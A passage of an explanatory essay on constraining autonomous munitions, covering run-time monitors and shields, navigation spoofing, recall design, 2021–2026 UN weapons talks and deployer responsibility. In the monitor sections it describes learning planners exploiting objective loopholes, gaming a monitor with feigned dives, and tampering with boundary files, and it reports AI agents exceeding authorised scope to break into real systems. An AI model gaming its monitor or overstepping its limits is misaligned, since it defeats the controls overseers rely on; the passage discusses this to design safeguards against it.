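Commanders can tolerate shorter tests if something other than the newly trained software keeps the munition within its bounds. Engineers can train the planning software to stay within them, for instance by penalising violations, but this works only if the software behaves as intended, which is in doubt when software exploits loopholes in its objective. Engineers can instead add a run-time monitor, a separate and simpler component that checks the weapon's actions against its bounds during the mission and can block any that would violate them. As long as the monitor works, it enforces the bounds even if the planning software does not behave as intended.

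### How a run-time monitor works

Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its standard form, which has a complex primary controller, a monitor, a backup controller and a switch. In the radar hunt, the munition would repeat these steps many times a second:

1. The planner proposes an action, such as flying on towards the edge of the area.
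2. The monitor predicts where that action would take the munition, and checks whether the backup could still keep it within its bounds from there.
3. If so, the switch passes the action on unchanged.
4. If not, the backup takes over, for instance by turning the munition into a holding circle.

The monitor has to look ahead because a vehicle can be within its limits and already certain to break them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. A munition cannot stop in the air, so what matters is how tightly it turns. At speed v and bank angle φ, the radius of its turn is

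r = v² / (g × tan φ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 metres a second and a bank of 30 degrees, r is about 440 metres, so a munition flying straight at the boundary must start turning at least that far inside it. At twice the speed it needs almost 1.8 km. If engineers simply closed off a 440-metre strip inside the boundary, they would lose about a fifth of the tight envelope. A monitor that predicts the flight path can let the munition fly along the boundary and intervene only when it heads outwards. Strikes need the most care because nothing can undo them, so the monitor has to approve or refuse a strike before the munition commits to its dive.

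The main advantage of using a monitor is that it is much easier to verify than a planner. Conventional testing of an autonomous controller could take hundreds of billions of hours, according to Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*. Checking the monitor doesn't get harder as the planner grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the check when they update the planner. A software upgrade that made the planner better at finding loopholes would therefore not weaken the enforced bounds. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the earlier design's envelope.

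The F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system has the same structure, with a human pilot as the primary controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots do so. Commanders would also be tempted to switch off a munition's monitor if it kept blocking good attacks.

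Hobbs and colleagues give the system's reliability as 98%, which helped test pilots to trust it. That is impressive for a system that pilots rarely need, but it would be poor for one that restrains a planner which repeatedly tries to exceed its limits. If a monitor caught 98% of violations and the planner attempted ten in a mission, the chance that at least one got through would be 18%, assuming independent errors.

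### Shields for learning software

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, developed a version for software that learns by trial and error. Their "shield" is a monitor that a computer derives from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of how the environment can behave. The computer treats the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows, and forbids every action after which the environment could force a violation of the rule.

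One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank. Whenever the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, and up to two litres a second may flow in while nothing flows out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though the tank wouldn't overflow immediately.

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the learner's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement also works on software that has finished learning. Either way, engineers have to leave the shield on after training. Penalising the learner for each replaced action does not guarantee that it stops choosing such actions, and giving it the reward that the replacement earned does not discourage it from choosing them.

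Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in small simulations. A simulated car without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of its training, whereas the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, a submarine combat game, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing without changing performance. But the shield took its information directly from the simulator, while the learner used only the game's screen, and a munition's monitor has to work from sensors.

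The guarantee also holds only if the real environment does nothing that the model rules out. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a shield against a worst-case adversary, which is closer to war, but demonstrates it in grid worlds where the adversary's possible moves are known. Engineers would find it much harder to list everything an air-defence crew might do.

A shield also doesn't stop an optimiser from picking the best loophole in the written rules. A planner that trains with a monitor might even learn to exploit the monitor. In the earlier example, the planner made false dives to frighten a radar's crew into driving to town. If the rules forbade it to break off a dive, it could propose a dive that the monitor was sure to interrupt, and get the same result. Engineers could reduce this risk by "latching" the monitor, so that after one or two interventions the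 backup keeps control and the mission ends.

### Learning software in a fighter

The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used both taught and enforced limits when they let machine-learning software fly the X-62A, a modified F-16. The aircraft's "safety trips" monitor quantities such as speed, angle of attack and load on the airframe. If any of these quantities exceeds its limit, the trips switch off the experimental software and return control to a safety pilot on board.

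The software started in simulation, where it won all five of its dogfights against human pilots. It had not yet learned to follow safety guidelines, including those that stop a pilot from breaking the jet, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Flight tests began in December 2022, and in September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16.

Edwards Air Force Base reports 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software in less than a year. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, in dogfights whose results are classified. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the safety pilots had an off switch but never had to take over. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the safety trips let the team revise the software after a flight and fly the new version within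 hours.

Twenty-one flights without a takeover is a short record. By the rule used earlier for clean trials, a takeover could still be necessary on up to about 14% of flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine places all 21 flights before the dogfights, while other accounts seem to count the dogfights among the 21.

The programme's safety trips enforced limits on how the aircraft flew. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes an official update that lists weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire among the requirements that the team trained and tested the software to follow. The limits most like an operating envelope therefore appear to have been trained into the software, with a human on board in case it failed to follow them. The programme is good evidence that a monitor lets engineers try out learning software quickly, but it provides little evidence about enforcing limits on what a weapon attacks.

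A civil demonstration by Boeing and Collins Aerospace came closer to checking plans. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a neural network and a conventional planner that each proposed a route around another aircraft. A separate component assessed both routes and chose one. The engineers also tried a deliberately defective network, but Cofer gives no success rate.

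### Keeping the planner away from the monitor

*Certified Control* states that a monitor can be relied on only if engineers isolate it properly and its check is sufficient for safety. Isolation matters more as planners become more capable. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope during cybersecurity evaluations and broken into real organisations' systems. Capable software can therefore cross a boundary that its operators believed was secure. These incidents do not indicate how often a weapon would do so, because the agents worked with computers and networks, while a munition's planner may control only an engine, fins and a warhead.

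Engineers can take advantage of that difference by giving the monitor its own processor and memory and wiring the warhead's arming circuit through it, so that the planner cannot arm the warhead without the monitor. But if the planner can rewrite the file that stores the boundary's coordinates, the boundary does not actually constrain it.

### Which bounds a monitor can check

Even a well-isolated monitor depends on the quality of its information, and some bounds need much less information than others. The table ranks the bounds from easiest to hardest to check.

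| Bound | What the monitor needs to know | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Time since launch | The clock resets or accepts a false time signal |
| Number of engagements | Attacks so far | The count resets after a power failure |
| Permitted actions | The planner's command, and sometimes the surroundings | An allowed command has a harmful effect |
| Area | The weapon's true position | Navigation drifts, or an enemy jams or falsifies it |
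| Target class | What the object really is | A decoy or a civilian object matches the profile |

A timer needs only a clock, and even a cheap one is accurate enough for a 30-minute flight. The clock should not take its time from satellite navigation, because an enemy who falsifies the position signal may also falsify the time. A cap needs only a counter that survives a loss of power, and a munition that destroys itself when it strikes needs no counter. The monitor can also check simple commands, such as "transmit" or "arm", because they pass through it. Conditions such as "no building within 200 metres" are harder for it to check.

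Target class comes last because the monitor has to recognise objects, which is the task the planner may have got wrong. Cofer likewise calls perception the hardest kind of machine learning to verify. The bounds that are easy to check do little to control what the weapon hits. For example, a perfect timer would not stop the munition from striking the airport's radar five minutes after launch.

But a monitor can enforce part of a class limit without recognising the whole class. For example, it could allow a dive only while a simple receiver detects radar pulses from the aim point. It could not distinguish a military radar from a good decoy, but it would block a strike on the village's power line, which emits no radar pulses. The munition would lose its target if the radar switched off in time, as the Harpy does.

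### Lost and false positions

An area limit fails if the monitor is wrong about where the munition is. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed a proposed flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft in formation while a monitor kept it inside a geofence, a boundary defined by coordinates. They found that losing satellite navigation, communications or sensing could contribute to the aircraft leaving its permitted airspace. The test assumed daylight, good weather and no adversary, so keeping a weapon inside its area would be harder in war.

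If an enemy jams the satellite signal, the munition can estimate its position from its own measured movements, but the error grows with time. Suppose it grows by 100 metres a minute. To ensure that the munition stays inside the tight envelope, whose radius is about 4 km, the monitor has to keep it away from the edge by at least the size of the error.

| Minutes since the last good position | Necessary margin | Share of the tight envelope still usable |
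|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 km | 56% |
| 20 | 2 km | 25% |
| 30 | 3 km | 6% |

After 40 minutes, nothing is left and the munition must stop. Jamming then ends the mission without violating the limit, provided the monitor blocks strikes when the munition's position is uncertain.

A falsified signal is more dangerous because the monitor may not detect it. If an enemy shifts the munition's apparent position by 6 km, the munition could be over the airport while its instruments place it at the centre of its area. The monitor can detect a sudden jump by comparing the satellite position with the munition's own estimate, but a shift of less than 100 metres a minute would pass that comparison. Even so, the munition would stay inside the area if the monitor measured its margin from the munition's own estimate and used the satellite only as a cross-check.

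Bad data can also make the protection dangerous. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn that after a navigation failure, the F-16's system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore block the manoeuvre when a supporting system has failed, leaving the pilot in control. A munition has no pilot, so if the monitor failed, nothing would check the planner. The warhead should therefore stay unarmed when the monitor fails.

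### Errors the monitor shares

A planner and its monitor may make the same mistake, as may two munitions that have to agree on a target. Suppose the planner would attack 5% of the false targets it meets, and the monitor wrongly approves 10% of those attacks. If their errors are independent, the munition attacks 0.5% of false targets. But if both use the same camera and similar training images, the monitor might approve half of the planner's mistaken attacks because it makes the same error, and 10% of the rest. The munition would then attack 2.75% of false targets, more than five times as many.

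A monitor with a different sensor, such as a radio receiver beside the planner's camera, would share fewer errors with the planner. But a mistake by the engineers, such as a wrong coordinate in the mission file, could still affect both. A separate check can also fail on its own, as Patriot's electronic challenge to the Tornado did.

### Effects beyond the boundary

Even a perfect monitor checks only the quantities its designers chose, and these usually describe the weapon, not the effects of its attacks. If a munition cuts a power line inside its permitted area, a hospital 20 km away may lose electricity. The monitor would detect no violation, because the weapon's position, the time and the number of strikes would all be within the limits.

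Engineers could load a map of the electricity network and forbid strikes near it. But most indirect effects have no such map, and a small processor could not predict them in flight. Deployers have to look for these effects before launch, and the monitor can only enforce limits based on what they find.

### When the backup is dangerous

Run-time assurance works best when an obviously safe action is available. A ground robot can stop, and an aircraft near a mountain can climb. For a munition, aborting a doubtful strike is nearly always safer than carrying it out, but the munition still has to come down somewhere with a live warhead. If a ship's gun holds fire against an incoming missile, the crew may die.

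Backups can also conflict. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. If separate monitors handle the two dangers in order of urgency, the aircraft may avoid the ground by flying out of its area. NASA engineers combined ground avoidance, a geofence and forced landing in one design, and wrote rules for when safety should outrank the mission and when human life should outrank the aircraft. A munition would need a similar ranking, and staying inside the area should not always come first. For example, the munition should cross the boundary with its warhead disarmed if that is the only way to avoid a crowd.

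The backup doesn't need to be perfect if the monitor checks its plans too. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks in flight can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands. The method works by always keeping one plan that has already passed the check. For a munition, this could mean flying only where it can still reach an empty field chosen before launch. The proof covers the munition's path to the field, but someone may have walked into the field since the deployers last looked.

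### Recall and self-destruction

Deployers may want to recall a munition because the radar's crew has surrendered or a convoy has entered the area. The order works only if the munition receives it, and an enemy who expects an attack will probably jam the link. Jamming is also one reason armed forces want weapons that need no link, so they have to decide before launch what the munition will do if it receives no signal.

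Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, discussed in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended should end it or request further human input. Without a communications link, it cannot request input, so it should end the engagement. But this is only a partial solution, because the munition may detect nothing wrong with a mission that its deployers are trying to cancel.

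A safer design uses permission that expires. The deployers send a "continue" message every five minutes, and the munition stops attacking if the messages stop arriving, so the deployers can recall it by sending nothing. But an ordinary radio fault also ends the mission. If each message has a 90% chance of arriving, independently of the others, all six messages in a 30-minute mission arrive only 53% of the time. If the munition stops only after missing two in a row, 95% of missions can continue to the end, but the munition may go on attacking for up to ten minutes after the deployers want it to stop. The messages also need protection against forgery, or an enemy could keep a cancelled attack going.

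Once it has stopped attacking, the munition can return, land or destroy itself. Returning takes fuel and a reliable position, and the route may cross a town. Landing leaves explosives that a child or an enemy soldier could find. Self-destruction avoids that if it works, but even the treaty standard for scattered mines allows some failures. It also scatters fragments over whatever is below. A munition set to destroy itself after 30 minutes could be above a school at that moment, so it should first fly to its assigned empty field, with enough fuel in reserve to get there. If it has lost its position, it may not be able to find the field. The least bad option is then probably to disarm the warhead in the air and let the battery run down on the ground so that the fuse no longer works.

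## What states have said about limits

No treaty on autonomous weapons requires armed forces to set a time limit, a boundary or a maximum number of strikes. The general rules of IHL apply, and states have argued for more than a decade about whether to add specific ones. Most of this debate has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which includes the 1996 landmine protocol. States broadly accept that limits on an autonomous weapon's targets, area and duration are useful, but they disagree about whether these limits are obligatory and have not agreed on a figure for any of them.

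### From the ICRC's proposal to the rolling text

In May 2021 the ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. It also asked them to restrict all other autonomous weapons by limiting the types of target, the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, and the situations in which armed forces may use them, and by requiring human supervision.

CCW parties decide by consensus, so a few of them can block a decision that most support. At their Review Conference that December, a majority wanted to open treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch said Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this. The United States proposed spending two years on a code of conduct, but the proposal attracted little support.

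States set up the CCW's group of governmental experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In its 2023 report, the group took up part of the ICRC's list, agreeing that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The phrase "when necessary" left each state to judge when limits were needed. The report did not include a ban on targeting people.

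From 2024 the GGE on LAWS worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025 would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". It then lists measures that states "should" take. One is to ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. Another is to keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter" and use it only against "military objects".

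The reasoning is close to the idea that the reachable set should lie inside the considered set, because deployers limit what the weapon can do so that they can foresee what it will do. But the prohibition requires only as much foresight as IHL already does, and states disagree about how much that is. According to the United Nations' automatic, unofficial transcript of the September 2026 talks, Singapore's delegate said the legal standard was prospective and did not demand perfect prediction. Canada was open to limiting the wording to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate. On such a reading, deployers whose munition silenced a radar by cutting a village's power line might have complied, provided nobody could reasonably have expected it to do that.

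### Which limits survived

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The ICRC and several states had spent the preceding weeks trying to restore limits that had been removed from the drafts.

One provision in the December text contained both the restriction to military objects and the defined perimeter. The July draft no longer contained the restriction. The ICRC objected in August and proposed a clause limiting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, since an object that is a target only because of its use may be civilian again by the time of the strike. The July draft had four measures on human control where the December text had five, so the perimeter had apparently been removed too, although the limit on geographical scope largely overlaps with it.

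In the last week the chair circulated wording that left out the number of engagements. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it to be put back, and the ICRC said Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had asked for the same. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements, but wanted the text to give concrete guidance. It argued that making a weapon stop for reauthorisation after a certain number of engagements was a very practical way to keep its behaviour in line with the commander's intent. If the text doesn't mention the number of engagements, a state could interpret "scale" as the number of munitions it launches and set no limit on how many times each one attacks.

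On 3 September the chair presented another draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the relevant wording was essentially in line with the 2023 report, with clarifications to make it operational. The table compares the texts.

| Limit | 2023 report | December 2025 text | Chair's wording, final week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
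| Geographical scope | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of engagements | Only as "scale" | Yes | Only as "scale" |
| Defined perimeter | No | Yes | Apparently not |
| Military objects only | No | Yes | No |

The adopted report very probably keeps the limits on target types, duration and geographical scope, because none of them is among the removals from the final version listed in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). There is no sign that states restored the limit on the number of engagements or the restriction to military objects.

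It does list the removal of all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which Human Rights Watch blames on "certain states, including Russia and the United States". The ICRC had wanted to keep these requirements alongside the prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate. They matter for limits because restricting where a weapon attacks does not make its choices within that area easier to foresee. The chair presented the adopted report a few days later and said that it still required people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to the United Nations' transcript of the session, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

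The chair also dropped a paragraph against making or acquiring autonomous weapons that armed forces cannot use lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal.

### A group of targets or a class of targets

The final report also characterises lethal autonomous weapons, which determines what the limits apply to. The December text defined these weapons much as the ICRC does, and added that a weapon still belongs in this category if a person sets the target's parameters.

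In the last days of the talks, delegates asked what the draft meant by a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair answered that it meant a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack had determined themselves, such as a particular formation they had identified. He distinguished this from a class of targets within which the system decides what to engage. A weapon given such a class can still fall under the draft's characterisation of autonomous weapons.

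In the radar hunt, planners choose a group if they locate the four radars of one battery and assign munitions to those four. They choose a class if they set a munition to attack any radar of that type in the valley, even if they believe the valley contains only those four. If a fifth radar of that type arrives, it belongs to the class but not to the group. A munition that recognises targets only by their signals cannot distinguish the battery's radars from others of the same type, so its planners may think they have chosen a group when it will attack any member of a class. States that want to keep a weapon outside the rules will have an incentive to describe its targets as a group.

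The chair added that whether a system falls in the category depends on its capabilities, whatever main function its designers intended. A ship's gun with an automatic mode would presumably count even if its crew usually approves each shot. The radar-hunting munition would still count however small an area or short a flight an armed force gave it, as long as it selected its own target there.

### Whether the limits are obligations

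In the final week, states argued mostly about the words that introduce the list of measures. Israel wanted "can include, where appropriate", and described the measures as practical tools that may help in some circumstances. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh feared that words such as "can limit" would make essential safeguards optional, and Pakistan did not want states to select from the list "according to convenience".

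The ICRC argued that every measure was necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details would vary. It pointed out that the list was already undemanding, since it set no maximum area or time and some items required only that users *can* do something. Norway called the chair's introductory wording "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This wording helped the parties agree, but it also lets a state that sends out a weapon with no time limit say it has followed the text.

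Delegates also argued about whether setting limits before launch is enough. The chair's draft allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with IHL. Israel objected that the law does not require a human determination for each use. Norway feared that the wording would make a determination before activation always seem sufficient. The duty to take constant care to spare civilians can require a new assessment when circumstances change, and people must then be able to act on it. Pakistan worried that a state could make its assessment in good faith and have no way to restrain the weapon afterwards. Earlier in the debate, Singapore had objected to wording that would require people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation, because nobody could intervene meaningfully in an air-defence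 system that has seconds to respond.

Norway answered that such wording did not require constant control. If the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then. For a munition on a 30-minute flight over farmland, that seems to require either a working means of recalling it or a mission short enough that no new judgement is likely to be needed. Air defence at sea is easier to reconcile with Norway's position than Singapore suggested, because the crew can reassess the surroundings while the system waits for a threat and switch it off if an airliner approaches.

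### Positions on a treaty

The ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law, bans targeting people and restricts targets to military objectives by nature. Neither the July draft nor the September text includes that ban or restriction, but in August the ICRC called the July draft a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the United States and Russia argue that existing law is sufficient. In 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States called "context-appropriate human judgment and control" a new term that IHL does not require. It wanted the group to spell out existing rules and specific measures that help implement them. This position is compatible with limits on area and duration as good practice. In September 2026 the US delegate was mostly positive about the chair's draft and said the remaining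 work was to state the law accurately for countries party to different treaties.

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. It also called discussing the subject outside the CCW counterproductive. States that want a treaty have reason to disagree, because they negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, in processes where no single country had a veto.

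Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded several reservations. It said the text creates no obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument. It reads "must" in the text as referring only to duties each state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not want anyone to treat its agreement as evidence that the wording reflects customary law, which would bind it regardless.

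By early September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, according to Human Rights Watch. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and that another mandate only to discuss the subject would resolve nothing. Before the Review Conference in November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

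The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, Anews reported. The instrument could still be a binding protocol. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution that a committee of the UN General Assembly had approved in October, in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument.

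This is progress from 2021, when the parties agreed only to consider proposals over ten days of meetings. But the states that opposed a binding treaty can still block consensus in 2028.

### National policies

The United States already has a rule on limits in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2012 version required testing to ensure that a weapon would complete its engagements in a time frame consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that could not do so had to end the engagement or ask for human input. A January 2023 revision extended both requirements to geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints. No later revision appears to be public, and Sari (2026) still quotes the directive's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon.

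The directive is more practical than the Geneva texts because engineers have to show before fielding that the weapon can keep to its limits. Its term "operational constraints" is also broad enough to cover permitted actions, which the December text's list of limits omits. But the directive doesn't cap how wide the limits can be. A commander could let a munition search 5,000 square km for ten hours and still satisfy the rule, as long as the munition did what the commander intended. The rule also does little about constraints nobody thought to set. A munition that cut the village's power line in the right valley and within the half hour would have stayed within its area and time frame.

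British policy is less specific. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets need context-appropriate human involvement, which could mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operational parameters. In some circumstances, those parameters could therefore be the only human control that the policy requires during an attack.

In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their mission, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, a ban would affect almost nothing that an armed force would want. For example, a munition with a reliable off switch would be acceptable however large its search area.

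### Binding rules and missing numbers

Of all these texts, the Pentagon's directive comes closest to a binding limit on area and duration, but it binds only the US defence department, which can rewrite it. The 2023 report, the December text and the September report are not binding. Whatever the outcome of the Geneva talks, states must comply with IHL and with the weapons treaties they have joined, such as those on mines.

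None of the texts on autonomous weapons sets a maximum area or duration. One good reason is that the right limit depends on the place. In the earlier model, civilians entered the area at a rate of 0.2 an hour, and the chance that it was still clear after 30 minutes was 90%. At a tenth of that rate, as perhaps in a desert, the chance would take five hours to fall to 90%. At ten times the rate, it would fall to 37% after 30 minutes. A universal limit of 30 minutes would therefore be needlessly strict in the desert and far too long where civilians arrive most often.

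States could still agree on a maximum time that an autonomous weapon may stay active, just as they agreed that scattered anti-personnel mines must self-destruct within 30 days. A limit of 24 hours without renewed human authorisation, for instance, would prevent an armed force from leaving a weapon active for weeks, though it would not make a half-hour flight over a town any safer. Inspectors could also check a timer far more easily than they could check whether a commander had adequately anticipated the weapon's effects.

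## Whether limits make the deployer answerable

If states agreed that an autonomous weapon may stay active for no more than 24 hours, they would still not have settled who is responsible for what it hits after ten minutes. British policy already allows for attacks in which the parameters people set beforehand are the only human control. Whether anyone can fairly be held responsible for such an attack depends on how much responsibility people take on when they set those parameters.

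### The ownership argument

One argument holds that they take on all of it:

1. Deployers own the outcomes they considered and accepted before launch.
2. If the bounds are tight enough, the deployers considered and accepted every engagement the weapon could carry out.
3. So deployers own whatever the weapon does within its bounds.

A person owns an engagement if they are fairly answerable for it as their own decision, and not merely as an accident. An officer who orders a strike on a bridge owns its destruction. If her truck had skidded into the bridge and destroyed it, she might have to answer for driving too fast, but she would not have decided to destroy it.

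The second step is that the deployer has considered every attack the weapon could make within its limits. The argument is valid, but both premises are open to doubt, and even the writers closest to this view accept only part of it.

Schulzke thinks commanders can constrain a weapon's autonomy about as well as they can constrain a soldier's, and should be about as responsible for what the weapon does as for what a soldier does. In his view, designers are responsible for behaviour that comes from the hardware or software.

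In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) compare responsibility for an autonomous weapon to responsibility for a bridge. Engineers must build the bridge to a required degree of reliability (its "tolerance level"), an official inspects it, and drivers respect the posted weight limit. If a 7-ton truck brings down a bridge with a 5-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If the bridge falls because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are responsible, and probably the inspector is too. For an autonomous weapon, governments would set the required reliability, engineers would meet it, and commanders would keep to the specified parameters of use. A commander who went outside those parameters would be to blame for the unjust killings that followed. The weapons Simpson and Müller expect to be acceptable have tight bounds, such as one that patrols the border of eastern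 Ukraine and attacks only armoured vehicles and artillery.

But Simpson and Müller don't say that deployers are to blame for everything a weapon does within its limits. If a bridge collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, nobody is to blame, because nobody had a duty to build a stronger one. Similarly, if morality permits a weapon that attacks one civilian for every 100 combatants, nobody is to blame for the attack on that civilian. Simpson and Müller distinguish blame from responsibility. A company that sells a valuable anti-malarial drug, knowing that a few patients will hallucinate, may owe those patients compensation without having done anything wrong. A deployer who respected every limit might likewise be responsible without being to blame.

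*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a procedure that would enlarge the considered set and put it in writing. Weapons that will act when nobody can intervene would have an "advance control directive", similar to the advance care directive in which patients state what treatment they want once they can no longer decide. The commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts, slowing it down for weapons that act faster than people can follow and speeding it up for those that do almost nothing for weeks. The directive would then record details such as the authorised types of mission, the operating conditions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. After a strike, investigators could compare the strike with the directive instead of relying on what people remembered.

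Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the relevant information cannot be morally responsible for what follows, just as a patient whose doctors misled her has not validly agreed to a treatment. She also reports extensive evidence that medical directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Conditions near the end of life change rapidly, and the conversations behind the directives rarely go deep enough to cover them. Planning ahead is easier for weapons in that engineers can restrict what they do and they have no wishes that might change, but harder in that an enemy will try to create circumstances nobody planned for. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

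Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, offer a more general version, using automated cars and hiring software as examples. Car engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated car can drive itself. Their "moral operational design domain" adds the conditions in which a system ought to operate. A hammer can be used as a weapon, for example, but usually ought not to be. For a munition, the technical conditions might be clear weather and no jamming, and the moral condition might be that no civilians are within range of the blast.

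Tight limits alone do not ensure either of the two conditions for human control that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues draw from earlier philosophical work. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant people's moral reasons, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature and not to humidity. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must properly understand it, both technically and morally.

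### A radar on a hospital roof

Every strike can be described in many ways, and people can accept it under one description without having thought of the others. Suppose the deployers accept "a strike on any air-defence radar in this area", and the munition destroys a radar on the roof of a hospital. The strike fits that description, but it also fits "an attack that kills patients", which they never considered.

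Tighter limits do not solve this. Even if the permitted area were one square kilometre with a single radar in it, the strike could still surprise everyone because nobody knew what the radar was standing on.

A defender of the ownership argument can reply that deployers need to consider only the morally relevant features of a strike. The hospital affects whether they should attack, but the colour of the antenna and the day of the week don't. This seems right, and it makes the task manageable. But somebody has to list the relevant features, and any feature missing from the list can still cause a surprise.

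International law supplies much of the list, including hospitals, surrender, the wounded and the expected harm to civilians. Engineers shorten it, often without meaning to, because the weapon can respond only to what its sensors measure. The deployers' staff add what they know about the region. People who live there would probably add more, such as which generator keeps the clinic's refrigerators running. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want a system to follow the moral reasons of the relevant stakeholders, but acknowledge that it is hard to say who those people are. An army planning a secret attack also cannot ask the villagers, as a hiring company could ask some of its job applicants.

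Deployers can shorten the task by stating what must be absent for a strike to be acceptable. The description "a radar on open ground with no building or civilian within 200 metres" excludes the hospital and any other building, including kinds that nobody thought to list. It does not exclude a radar that shares a power cable with a distant clinic, or one whose crew has just surrendered by radio.

To test whether deployers really considered a feature, the tracking condition suggests asking what they would have done differently if it had been present. If staff checked the map for hospitals and would have moved the box to avoid one, their planning responded to hospitals, even though the munition cannot recognise them. If nobody checked, the box would have been the same with or without a hospital in it. Investigators could apply this test only if the planning records showed what staff looked for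 as well as what they allowed, so an advance control directive should include both.

Deployers can be answerable for some engagements they never considered, if they should have checked for them. A driver who runs over a child while reading a text message is answerable for the death, and not just for reading, because watching the road is meant to prevent such deaths. Deployers who neglected to look for hospitals are likewise answerable for an attack on one. The responsibility gap is therefore smaller than it first appears, since it contains only the engagements that careful deployers would also have failed to anticipate.

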